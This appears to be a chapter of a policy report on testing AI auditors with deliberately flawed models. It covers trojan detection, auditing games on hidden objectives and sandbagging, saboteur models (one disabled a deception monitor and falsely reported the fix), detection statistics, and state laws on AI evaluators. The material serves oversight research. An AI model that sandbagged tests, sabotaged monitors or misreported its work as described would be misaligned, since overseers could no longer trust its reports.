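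The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The measure is harder to game, but it does not show how many clean models the detector would flag, because that depends on the suspicion threshold the user sets.

The most successful detectors worked backwards from a model's behaviour to the trigger or the planted response. Reese and colleagues list scores for this approach in 17 rounds, and the best team reached at least 0.9 in 15 of them. Its lowest score was 0.71, for models that analyse network traffic.

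In an April 2024 round on language models, two teams' detectors of this kind scored a perfect 1.0. One of them, from Purdue University, tried every possible first word of a response and looked for a sentence that the model completed with unusual certainty. This worked because a trojaned model learns its planted response so firmly that, once it has produced the first word, it tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

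### Why perfect scores were misleading

The perfect scores came from a test set of only 12 models, and NIST had included a trojaned model in that round only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the best detectors from four teams, all with perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers were too unreliable to meet this standard. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A trigger that works only occasionally might still be enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

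Weak triggers did not always defeat the detection software. In an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when the evaluators made the same change.

Still, the April 2024 result points to a problem in building seeded models. Builders have to confirm that the flaw is there, so they tend to keep the models in which it shows up reliably. Auditors will probably find the flaw most easily in those same models.

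Detectors written for one kind of model often failed on another, and false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model can make the same mistake over and over, which looks much like a trojan.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores. Their input can be almost any text, and a trigger could be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The programme did not cover the largest models, or AI agents that act on their own. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems.

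### Human teams and a hidden objective

TrojAI's detectors were built to find a known kind of flaw. Someone auditing a commercial model usually doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for. *Auditing games* are closer to that situation, because one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue *reward hacking* and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the system that grades a model without doing what the graders want. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount.

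The game showed that skilled people can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would, since only four teams searched for a single flaw. It also couldn't measure false alarms, because the builders did not create any unflawed models as decoys.

### Models that hide what they can do

Taylor and colleagues included models without planted flaws in their game, and the investigators falsely accused most of them. Taylor and most of the other researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they ran the game with colleagues from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI.

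The planted flaw was *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide what safeguards the models need. A model that sandbags on those tests could be released to the public with too few safeguards.

A team of three or four people built the models, and another team of three or four investigated them. The teams first played a trial game with five fairly simple models. In 40 person-hours, the investigators caught one of the two sandbagging models and did not wrongly flag any of the three sound ones.

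The builders then made five harder models. They taught the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so that their mistakes would look natural, and gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the investigators. In the first stage, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second stage, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To clear a model, they had to put the chance that it was sandbagging at 50% or less.

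| Model | What it really was | Suspicion after stage one | Suspicion after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| **Baobab** | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple** | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| **Yew** | Sound, and less capable than its size suggested | 95% | 95% |

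The investigators judged one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Random guessing would have given two or three right answers on average. Their suspicion percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required them to assign a sandbagger at least 90% suspicion to win.

After the first stage, the investigators wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar sandbagged more widely than any other model. They were right to suspect Oak, though their strongest suspicion concerned a reasoning test on which it was not sandbagging.

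The investigators' strangest mistake was to suspect Yew, a copy of a small model that they knew to be sound and had for comparison. Yew had extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger, so the investigators expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. People who know they are in a game like this look for cheats, which may produce more false alarms than a routine audit would.

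### What more access added

Access to the models' internal activity could have helped the investigators in the first stage. They used *probes*, simple programs that look for patterns of activity associated with deception, and only Cedar produced consistently high readings. But the builders had given Baobab and Oak a habit of using double negatives, which they guessed would set off the probes. The investigators could see that some of the alarms were false but had no good way to correct for them, so they mostly ignored the probes.

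Permission to train the models made a bigger difference. In the second stage, the investigators trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores rose so sharply that they changed their minds about Cedar. They ran out of time before trying the same method on Oak. The researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points.

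Training on a correct answer also improved some of the models with no planted flaw. One of these, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the investigators continued to suspect it. The method is therefore better at recovering a hidden ability than at proving that the model was hiding it. That may be enough for many safety decisions. A developer who wants to know whether a model can help a hacker needs its best score, regardless of why it scored lower before.

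Taylor and colleagues say that with only ten models and one team of investigators in the game, they "cannot estimate quantitative detection metrics or provide statistical guarantees".

### Saboteurs that don't hide

Anthropic tested its own audits on a flaw that was much easier to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitors other AI systems for deception, one of the models switched off the detection and reported that the problem was fixed.

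The auditor, Samuel Bowman, has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and co-wrote the study. He received the three saboteurs and two sound models without knowing which was which. Petri, an AI agent that tests other models, had already held about 2,100 conversations with them. Bowman read a selection of the most worrying conversations and classified all five correctly within two hours.

The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had noticed clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of results. Even the sound models in this experiment misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial ones do, which helped to hide the sabotage. An audit report that gives only averages could omit a serious flaw that the auditor has already seen.

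Bowman's perfect result and the poor one in the sandbagging game are not directly comparable, because the flaws and methods differed. But in both cases, flaws the builders made little effort to hide were fairly easy to find. Treutlein and colleagues say that future tests should use subtler saboteurs, including models that recognise an audit and behave well during it.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know what the planted flaw is. They are also expensive and scarce. An AI agent can start each investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run the same game hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time.

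Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents that audit AI models. One played the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams and found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts under realistic conditions. Another, which held hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic has also released an open copy of the model from the original game so that outsiders can test their own agents on it.

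AuditBench involved far more repetition. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with 13 different sets of tools. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set, for a total of more than 11,600 investigations. It made ten guesses about the hidden habit at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

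| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary chat only** | 35.5% |
| **Chat, plus a helper that writes many passages for the model to continue** | 58.0% |
| **Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages** | 53.2% |
| **Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it** | 51.6% |
| **Chat, plus reports of earlier conversations by Petri** | 30.9% |
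| **Chat, plus a way of adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty** | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the models' internals. Each used a second AI model to write a large and varied set of inputs, because the agent did not use the same techniques well on its own. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could have asked a model to continue a passage of text, it never did.

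More information sometimes made the agent perform worse. When the researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often produced confessions to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't understand it. For example, one tool linked a model's activity to the format of programming competitions. The model's planted flaw was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

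Regulators may still find access to a model's internals useful. These tools helped with some of the easier models, and a stronger agent or an experienced person might learn more from them. But access only helps an auditor who knows how to use it, as the investigators in the sandbagging game also found.

### What AuditBench leaves out

Every model in AuditBench has a planted habit, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. The agent also gets ten guesses, which makes success easier.

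*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses the same fictional assistant but lets the auditor answer that the model has no hidden habit. The auditor, an AI model, reads a set of the assistant's answers and describes the habit it suspects. But it is also instructed to commit to the most likely habit "even if the evidence is weak", which probably encourages false alarms. Small changes in wording like this could matter a good deal, because an AI auditor may take them literally.

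### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a flaw deliberately trained into a model may be easier or harder to find than one that arises on its own, and there is evidence for both.

AuditBench shows how much the method of planting a flaw matters. All its models were built from the same Llama model and the same set of 14 habits. The auditing agent's success rate, averaged across all the tools, was 51% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but only 22% on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a commercial model with a flaw its developer has overlooked.

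Planted flaws may be too easy to find because training on a narrow set of examples leaves traces that a real flaw might not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. In their own tests, when the agent made one model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This leftover from training led the agent directly to the planted habit of going easy on Anthropic's researchers.

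TrojAI's testers noticed a similar effect when they made many flawed models from one original. Detectors could look for odd differences from that original, which made the trojans significantly easier to find. The testers trained models from scratch where they could, but that was too expensive for language models, so the detectors' perfect scores on language models came from the easier kind of test.

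Some models also develop something like a trojan by accident. For example, if every picture of a cow in the training data has grass in it, a model may learn to look for grass instead of cows. Reese and colleagues say these natural trojans are generally harder to detect in language models than planted ones, though their experiment used only planted trojans.

Natural flaws also complicate scoring. TrojAI's detectors sometimes flagged supposedly clean models that had picked up accidental weaknesses, and the scoring counted this as a false alarm, so a detector could lose marks for finding a real problem. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing faults, so their agent could also report a real problem and get no credit for it. Houston's crime laboratory had the same difficulty when its quality division accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample.

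Planted flaws may also be too hard to find. The builders in the sandbagging game knew roughly which methods the investigators would use and designed their models to defeat them, whereas nobody designs an accidental flaw to escape detection. The builders also trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might first write out its plan, as many current models do when they work through a problem, and an auditor could read it. Taylor and colleagues think their assumption that models can sandbag without such reasoning is probably too pessimistic for today's systems, though it fits a developer who sets out to fool an evaluator.

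The same game may also have been too easy because training on one correct answer reliably undid the planted sandbagging. Such training might not work on a model that actively resists retraining and underperforms because of a goal it has developed.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many types of seeded model, because the results depend heavily on how the builders planted the flaw. A tool that works on only one type may just be detecting how the builders made those models, much as airport screeners learned to recognise the tester's bag.

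Automated auditors can find some flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic's auditing agents found that its Claude 4 models tended to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But a list of such discoveries, like an inspector's findings, leaves out whatever the auditor missed.

A more direct comparison would use real flaws that users discovered only after a model's release. Researchers could give the original model to auditors who had not heard about the flaw and see how many found it. This would be difficult with AI auditors, whose training data may describe the flaw.

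## How much a detection rate from planted cases proves

In the leaked airport tests of 2015, screeners stopped three of 70 testers (4%). When GAO tested three ethics boards, two of them (67%) objected to the gel. The airport detection rate is much stronger evidence than the ethics board rate because it comes from many more planted cases.

A tester can use statistics to estimate how far chance might have moved each detection rate and how many planted cases a more precise estimate would need. But if the planted cases look nothing like real violations, sending more of them won't show how often the oversight body detects real ones.

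### From a count to a range

The usual model treats each planted violation as a toss of a biased coin. The overseer catches it with a fixed probability d, and the result has no effect on the next one. The probability of exactly k catches from n plants is then:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × d^k × (1 − d)^(n − k)

The part in square brackets counts the orders in which the catches could occur. Two catches from three boards can happen in three orders, so if each board had a 60% chance of objecting, the probability of that result would be 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 43%.

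A tester has to infer the detection rate, d, from the number of planted cases caught. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval covers the rates that are reasonably compatible with that number. If the true rate were at the lower end, the overseer would have only a 2.5% chance of catching at least as many cases as it did, and if it were at the upper end, only a 2.5% chance of catching that many or fewer. For two catches out of three, the lower end solves 3d² − 2d³ = 0.025, which gives 9%, and the upper end solves 1 − d³ = 0.025, which gives 99%. Larger samples need software, and NIST's statistics handbook explains the calculation.

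| Test | Caught | Detection rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airport checkpoints, 2015 (leaked)** | 3 of 70 | 4% | 1–12% |
| **Ethics boards, unsafe study** | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9–99% |
| **Energy Star, applications decided** | 2 of 17 | 12% | 1–36% |
| **Health insurance, 2025 coverage** | 1 of 19 | 5% | 0.1–26% |
| **Human teams, hidden objective in an AI model** | 3 of 4 | 75% | 19–99% |

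The ethics board result is compatible with almost any detection rate. The insurance result also comes from a small sample, but it rules out good performance.

Many reports use a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. For the airport tests it gives a range from −0.5% to 9%, although a detection rate can't be negative. For an overseer that catches ten plants out of ten, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, even though ten catches don't prove that the overseer would catch every violation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small AI evaluations and found that this formula usually understates the uncertainty. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

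Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is often wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass/fail results. The choice hardly matters for the airport tests, where the Wilson interval is 1.5% to 12%, but for the ethics boards it narrows the range to 21% to 94%. A government considering whether to revoke a licence might reasonably keep the exact interval despite its extra width.

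All these intervals require independent results, which repeated examinations of one planted case don't provide. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US military handbook on measuring how well inspectors find cracks and other flaws, illustrates the problem with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors look at the same apple and agree that it is red, the tester learns something about the inspectors but no more about the barrel than a single inspection would show.

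The four teams in Anthropic's auditing game likewise searched a single model. AuditBench ran 896 investigations with each set of tools, but its 56 models had only 14 different planted behaviors. More runs on the same 14 behaviors would not show how well the tools detect others.

Planted cases can also come in clusters. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and a system that misunderstands a paper may miss several of its errors at once. If each paper had ten errors and the correlation between results within a paper was 0.2, the 100 errors would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clusters is unreliable in small samples.

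### How many plants a claim needs

A perfect score on 29 plants shows with 95% confidence that an overseer catches more than 90% of violations. An overseer with a true rate of exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 plants in a row (0.9^29). With 28 plants, the chance is 5.2%, just over the 5% limit. By the same calculation, showing a rate above 95% takes 59 plants without a miss.

NASA uses the 29-plant rule for people who inspect critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*). Good inspectors often fail this test. Someone who really catches 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, and someone who catches 98% has a 56% chance. A tester can allow one miss by using 46 plants, or two by using 61. With 46 plants and one permitted miss, the 98% inspector's chance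 of passing rises to 77%.

A tester needs far fewer plants to prove that an overseer is bad than to prove that it is good. If a tester sends two plants and the overseer misses both, its detection rate is below 78% with 95% confidence. This holds only if the tester fixed the number of plants in advance, because even a very good overseer will eventually miss two in a row if the testing continues.

Telling two overseers apart usually takes more plants than checking one against a standard. A common formula for the number each overseer needs is:

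n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equally good overseers to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For an evaluator that catches 60% and another that catches 80%, the formula gives 81.1, so each needs 82 plants. If the rates are 60% and 70%, each needs 356 plants, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample.

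A tester can often save work by giving both evaluators the same planted cases. If the better evaluator catches everything the weaker one does, about 40 shared cases are enough to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 80%. If their misses are unrelated, sharing hardly reduces the number of cases each evaluator needs, but the tester still has to build only one set. Sharing also makes the test harder to keep secret, because the evaluators may discuss their cases and notice that they are identical.

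The same reasoning applies to comparing one overseer at two times. At American checkpoints, the leaked detection rates were about 4% in 2015 and 20% in 2017. If the second round also had 70 tests, the rise to 14 catches would be too large to put down to chance. With only ten tests, two catches could easily have been luck.

A government that tests many evaluators also has to expect some wrong verdicts. If each of ten adequate evaluators has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is 40%. Retesting those that fail would catch most of these mistakes, but it would require more plants and delay the removal of an inadequate evaluator.

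NASA often struggles to make even 29 suitable cracks, so Koshti and colleagues describe a method that works with as few as ten. It uses the strength of the instrument's signal, which is more informative than a hit or miss. An AI evaluator's stated percentage of suspicion might be used in the same way. But the NASA method relies on assumptions about how the signals vary, and the investigators in the sandbagging game reported 95% suspicion of a sound model, so such percentages can be unreliable.

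### Why clean controls matter

If a test includes no clean cases, an overseer that rejects everything gets a perfect score, and the false-alarm rate is hard to estimate later. Prosser (2023) told an aviation conference that a 1970s study of crack detection had used no unflawed specimens, so NASA's reanalysis could not estimate how often the inspectors had raised false alarms.

The military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1823A* recommends at least three unflawed inspection sites for every flawed one, partly "to preclude guessing". It also calls for at least 100 unflawed sites when the false alarm rate has to be below 1%. But an overseer with no false alarms in 100 clean cases has shown, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 clean cases without a false alarm.

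Suppose a government gives each of two overseers 100 planted violations and 300 clean controls. Overseer A catches more violations but also flags many more clean cases. The last three rows of the table show what the measured rates would produce in 2,000 real cases, 100 of which contain violations.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted violations caught** | 90 of 100 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
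| **Clean controls flagged** | 90 of 300 (30%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| **Real violations caught** | 90 | 80 |
| **Sound cases flagged** | 570 | 95 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 14% | 46% |

A government that looked only at the first row would choose A, which in practice catches ten more violations but wrongly flags 475 more sound cases. Choosing A makes sense only if missing one violation is worse than about 47 false alarms. That may be true at an airport, but it is much less likely for a product certifier whose false alarms keep sound products off the market.

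*Youden's J* combines the two rates by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.75, while an overseer that rejects everything scores zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for choosing AI systems that judge other systems' outputs, partly because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. This makes overseers easier to compare, but the right choice of overseer does depend on how common violations are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a regulator should publish both rates and not just their difference.

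*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula for removing the effect of false alarms from an estimate of how many real violations exist:

Share of cases with violations = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

A flags 660 of the 2,000 cases, or 33%, so the formula gives a violation rate of (0.33 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 5%, which is correct. But A raised 90 false alarms on 300 clean controls, so its underlying false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 36%. At 25%, the 2,000 cases would contain about 246 violations, and at 33% they would contain none. A's flags are so unreliable that even 300 clean controls are too few for a useful estimate.

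### Estimating the flaws that remain

Fault seeding uses a detection rate to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to the software engineer Harlan Mills. Biologists use a similar method to count fish. They release tagged fish into a lake and later see what share of the catch has tags.

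Suppose reviewers find s of S planted flaws and n of N real ones. The method assumes that these shares are equal:

s ÷ S = n ÷ N, so N = n × S ÷ s

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws and nine real ones, the program began with about 9 × 20 ÷ 12 = 15 real flaws, so about six remain.

Chance alone makes this figure rough. Finding 12 of 20 planted flaws is compatible with a detection rate from 36% to 81%, which would leave between two and 16 real flaws unfound. This range doesn't account for luck in finding the nine real ones. The formula also fails if reviewers find none of the planted flaws, because it then divides by zero. The Polytechnic Institute of New York report gives a corrected version that avoids this and is less biased in small samples. In this example, it gives about 14.5 real flaws instead of 15.

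The assumption that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find is a bigger problem. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares it to estimating the number of trout in a lake by tagging chub, a different fish. The method works only if trout and chub are equally easy to catch, or if someone knows how they differ in that respect. In the example, reviewers found 60% of the planted flaws, but their detection rate for real ones might be higher or lower.

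| Share of real flaws that reviewers find | Real flaws at the start | Real flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 10 | 1 |
| **60% (same as planted flaws)** | 15 | 6 |
| **45%** | 20 | 11 |
| **30%** | 30 | 21 |

If real flaws are half as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated total doubles, but the estimated number still undetected more than triples. Governments usually care about the second number.

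A tester can partly check the estimate without planting anything by having two reviewers search independently. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 25, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 6, or about 83. This estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to find, because both reviewers find the same easy ones and their lists overlap too much. It is too high when the reviewers use very different techniques, because their lists then overlap too little. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind fault seeding "troubling" but considers an estimate with known weaknesses better than a guess, especially alongside estimates from other methods.

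### Problems that more plants won't fix

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. A tester who plants 10,000 unrepresentative cases will get a very narrow interval around the wrong detection rate.

A detection rate from planted cases can mislead if the plants differ from real violations. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of forged documents and 40% of missing ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 65%. But if four out of five real violations are missing documents and the rest are forged, the overseer catches only 50% of real violations. Testers can correct for this by reporting each type separately and weighting the results by how common each type is among real violations. This requires a record of real violations, which is biased towards the kinds that overseers already catch. Accidents, whistleblowers and court cases can reveal some of the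 others, but collecting them takes years.

Copying real violations closely also costs money. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* warns that machine-cut notches are a poor substitute for metal fatigue cracks, and that unrealistic flaws can make a test "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". According to the handbook, the ideal test set is real parts that cracked in service, if enough exist and their cracks can be measured. For neural networks, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes matching the difficulty of planted and real faults as a complicated problem, and the experiments on seeded models support this.

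Overseers may also recognise the plants. If they recognise 40% of them and catch all of those, an overall detection rate of 80% means they caught only 67% of the rest. A tester can ask overseers to report suspected plants, as Houston's crime laboratory does, and calculate the rate with and without those cases. This takes little effort but misses suspicions that overseers don't report.

A more thorough check is to test overseers both openly and in disguise and compare the results. *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) used this design to study laboratories that measure lead in blood. The design requires a second set of tests and someone who can slip the disguised ones into ordinary work. The difference between the two detection rates measures only the effect of the disguise. If the overseers recognized the disguised tests, the two rates could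 agree and both be too high.

An overseer that knows which kinds of violation to expect can train for them and neglect everything else. *Fault-Based Testing* gives the equivalent example of fishing with special bait for chub, which makes the share of tagged fish in the catch useless for estimating the rest. The tester can keep some types of violation in reserve and compare the overseer's results on familiar and unfamiliar types. But a new type is expensive to develop and loses its value after a few uses, because overseers learn about it. Changing all the types every year would also make it impossible to follow a trend, so the tester also needs a fixed core of plants. To detect a drop in the overseer's detection rate from 80% on familiar types to 60% on new ones, the tester would need about 82 plants of each.

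Finally, a single rate can hide failures on the violations that matter most. If a test has 80 mild violations and 20 grave ones, an overseer that catches 76 of the mild ones and four of the grave ones has an overall rate of 80%, but it catches only 20% of the grave ones, with a confidence interval from 6% to 44%. Pooling easy and hard cases also distorts estimates of how many violations remain undetected. The Polytechnic Institute of New York report gives a made-up example of a program with 2,000 errors of varying difficulty and two independent reviewers, ignoring chance variation. Estimating the total from the overlap between the reviewers' lists, as if all the errors were equally hard to find, gives only about 1,706. The estimate is too low because both reviewers found a larger share of the easy errors than of the harder ones, which makes their lists overlap more than the method assumes.

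Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity solves this, but each level then needs its own sample. Showing a detection rate above 90% for five levels would take 145 plants without a single miss, although the levels could often share clean controls. Crack inspectors can use fewer test cases because cracks vary in size. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* fits a curve that relates size to the chance of detection, and recommends at least 60 flaws in total for hit-or-miss results. The aim is to find "the largest crack the system can miss". A forged licence or a hidden behaviour in an AI model has no obvious size, so a tester would first have to devise a scale of difficulty and show that detection changes steadily along it.

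## Seeding flawed models into the work of licensed AI evaluators

A government that licenses private AI evaluators could covertly include an occasional model with a known flaw among the real ones they evaluate, much as Houston's crime laboratory tests its analysts. But a crime laboratory handles thousands of cases a year, while an AI evaluator might handle a dozen, so it would take years to measure one evaluator's detection rate.

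### From stress tests to seeded models

The idea combines two existing proposals. In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, a government sets an outcome and licenses any private regulator whose methods achieve it. AI companies can choose a licensed regulator and switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that.

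The licence is therefore only as reliable as the government's tests. Hadfield and Clark suggest several tests, which vary by industry. For drones with facial recognition, a government might "stress test a regulator's procedures" by trying to break into the drones' algorithms or data. They think this kind of supervision could be easier than ordinary regulation, because a government would watch "five or ten regulators" instead of, for example, 1,000 companies.

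The other proposal, from Kalkar and colleagues, is to give individual evaluators hidden proficiency tests. An accredited body would run them under the international standard for such tests. Kalkar and colleagues don't say what a hidden test would contain, but a model with planted flaws is the obvious candidate, since the evaluator's job is to find faults in AI models.

### What the laws say

Four US states have passed laws on AI auditors or independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Congress has two proposals. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the situation in October 2026.

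| Law or proposal | Status | Must developers be evaluated? | Who approves evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Enacted | No | Government Operations Agency |
| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Enacted | No, voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No body named |
| **Virginia HB 797** | Enacted | No, study only | Not applicable |
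| **Great American AI Act** | Federal discussion draft | Twice-yearly audits of frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** | Introduced in Congress | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

None of the state laws creates the market that Hadfield and Clark describe. California will approve evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them, while Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but doesn't license them. The federal proposals would license evaluators and require developers to hire them.

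Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026) describes the audit as an annual compliance check and lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

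California's law gives its agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not mention planted cases, so it neither authorises nor forbids them. The agency must consider suspending an IVO for conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its competence, which could presumably include missing several planted flaws. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers the registration of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

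An earlier version of SB 813 would have given evaluators much more power. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. If an evaluator had missed a flaw, its certification could have given the developer a legal defence. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

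Connecticut's pilot may be the easiest place to try planted cases. The state can approve up to five evaluators, and a research institute must assess the programme and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The institute will need some measure of how well the evaluators perform, and a few planted cases could provide one.

Kalkar and colleagues do not mention a power to use decoys in any of these laws or bills. Their summary could have left out such a detail, but a government should not assume it may deceive evaluators unless the law clearly says so.

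The laws also limit what a tester could fairly plant. Illinois requires a compliance audit, and California defines an AI audit as a check of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An auditor could do that job properly without discovering that a model secretly sabotages code. Overlooking a planted fault counts as a miss only if the auditor was supposed to look for it, so under these laws a false safety record may be a better test than a seeded model.

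### Why paying for catches fails

A government can also influence evaluators through their pay. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a regulatory market for AI and found that the most obvious payment scheme would make the market collapse.

In the model, each private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection. In the main example, a careful regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies and a careless one catches none. Being careful costs the regulator 1 unit of profit per company. AI companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to operate safely. Some companies are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only when their regulator is careful.

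Bova and colleagues compared two schemes. A *bounty* pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed a violation. The table applies the paper's formulas to a payment of 1.2 units, the amount in its main example.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
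|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Always unsafe** | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| **Safe only if the regulator is careful** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters its companies from violations, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit, while a careless regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore learn to stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

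A bounty of 1.2 is too small. Even if every company were unsafe, a careful regulator would earn only 0.72 on average, less than the cost of being careful. But raising the bounty wouldn't solve the main problem, because a regulator with no violations to catch earns nothing however large the bounty is.

Under the vigilant scheme, the careful regulator in the last row keeps its payment and makes 0.2, while the careless one misses an unsafe company and loses its payment. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. Many regulators became careful where society would want companies to be safer. Others did not, partly because careless regulators earn more when companies are safe anyway (the first row). Regulators then become complacent, and unsafe companies can return.

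### Why the detection rate has to be known

The vigilant scheme works only if the government discovers the misses. The table assumes that it discovers every one, which no real government could do. Suppose it discovers only a share m of them. A careless regulator then keeps its payment whenever the government overlooks its mistake. In the last row, being careful is worthwhile only if 1.2 × m is greater than 1, so the government would have to discover at least 83% of misses. If it discovered only 10%, the payment would have to exceed 10 units.

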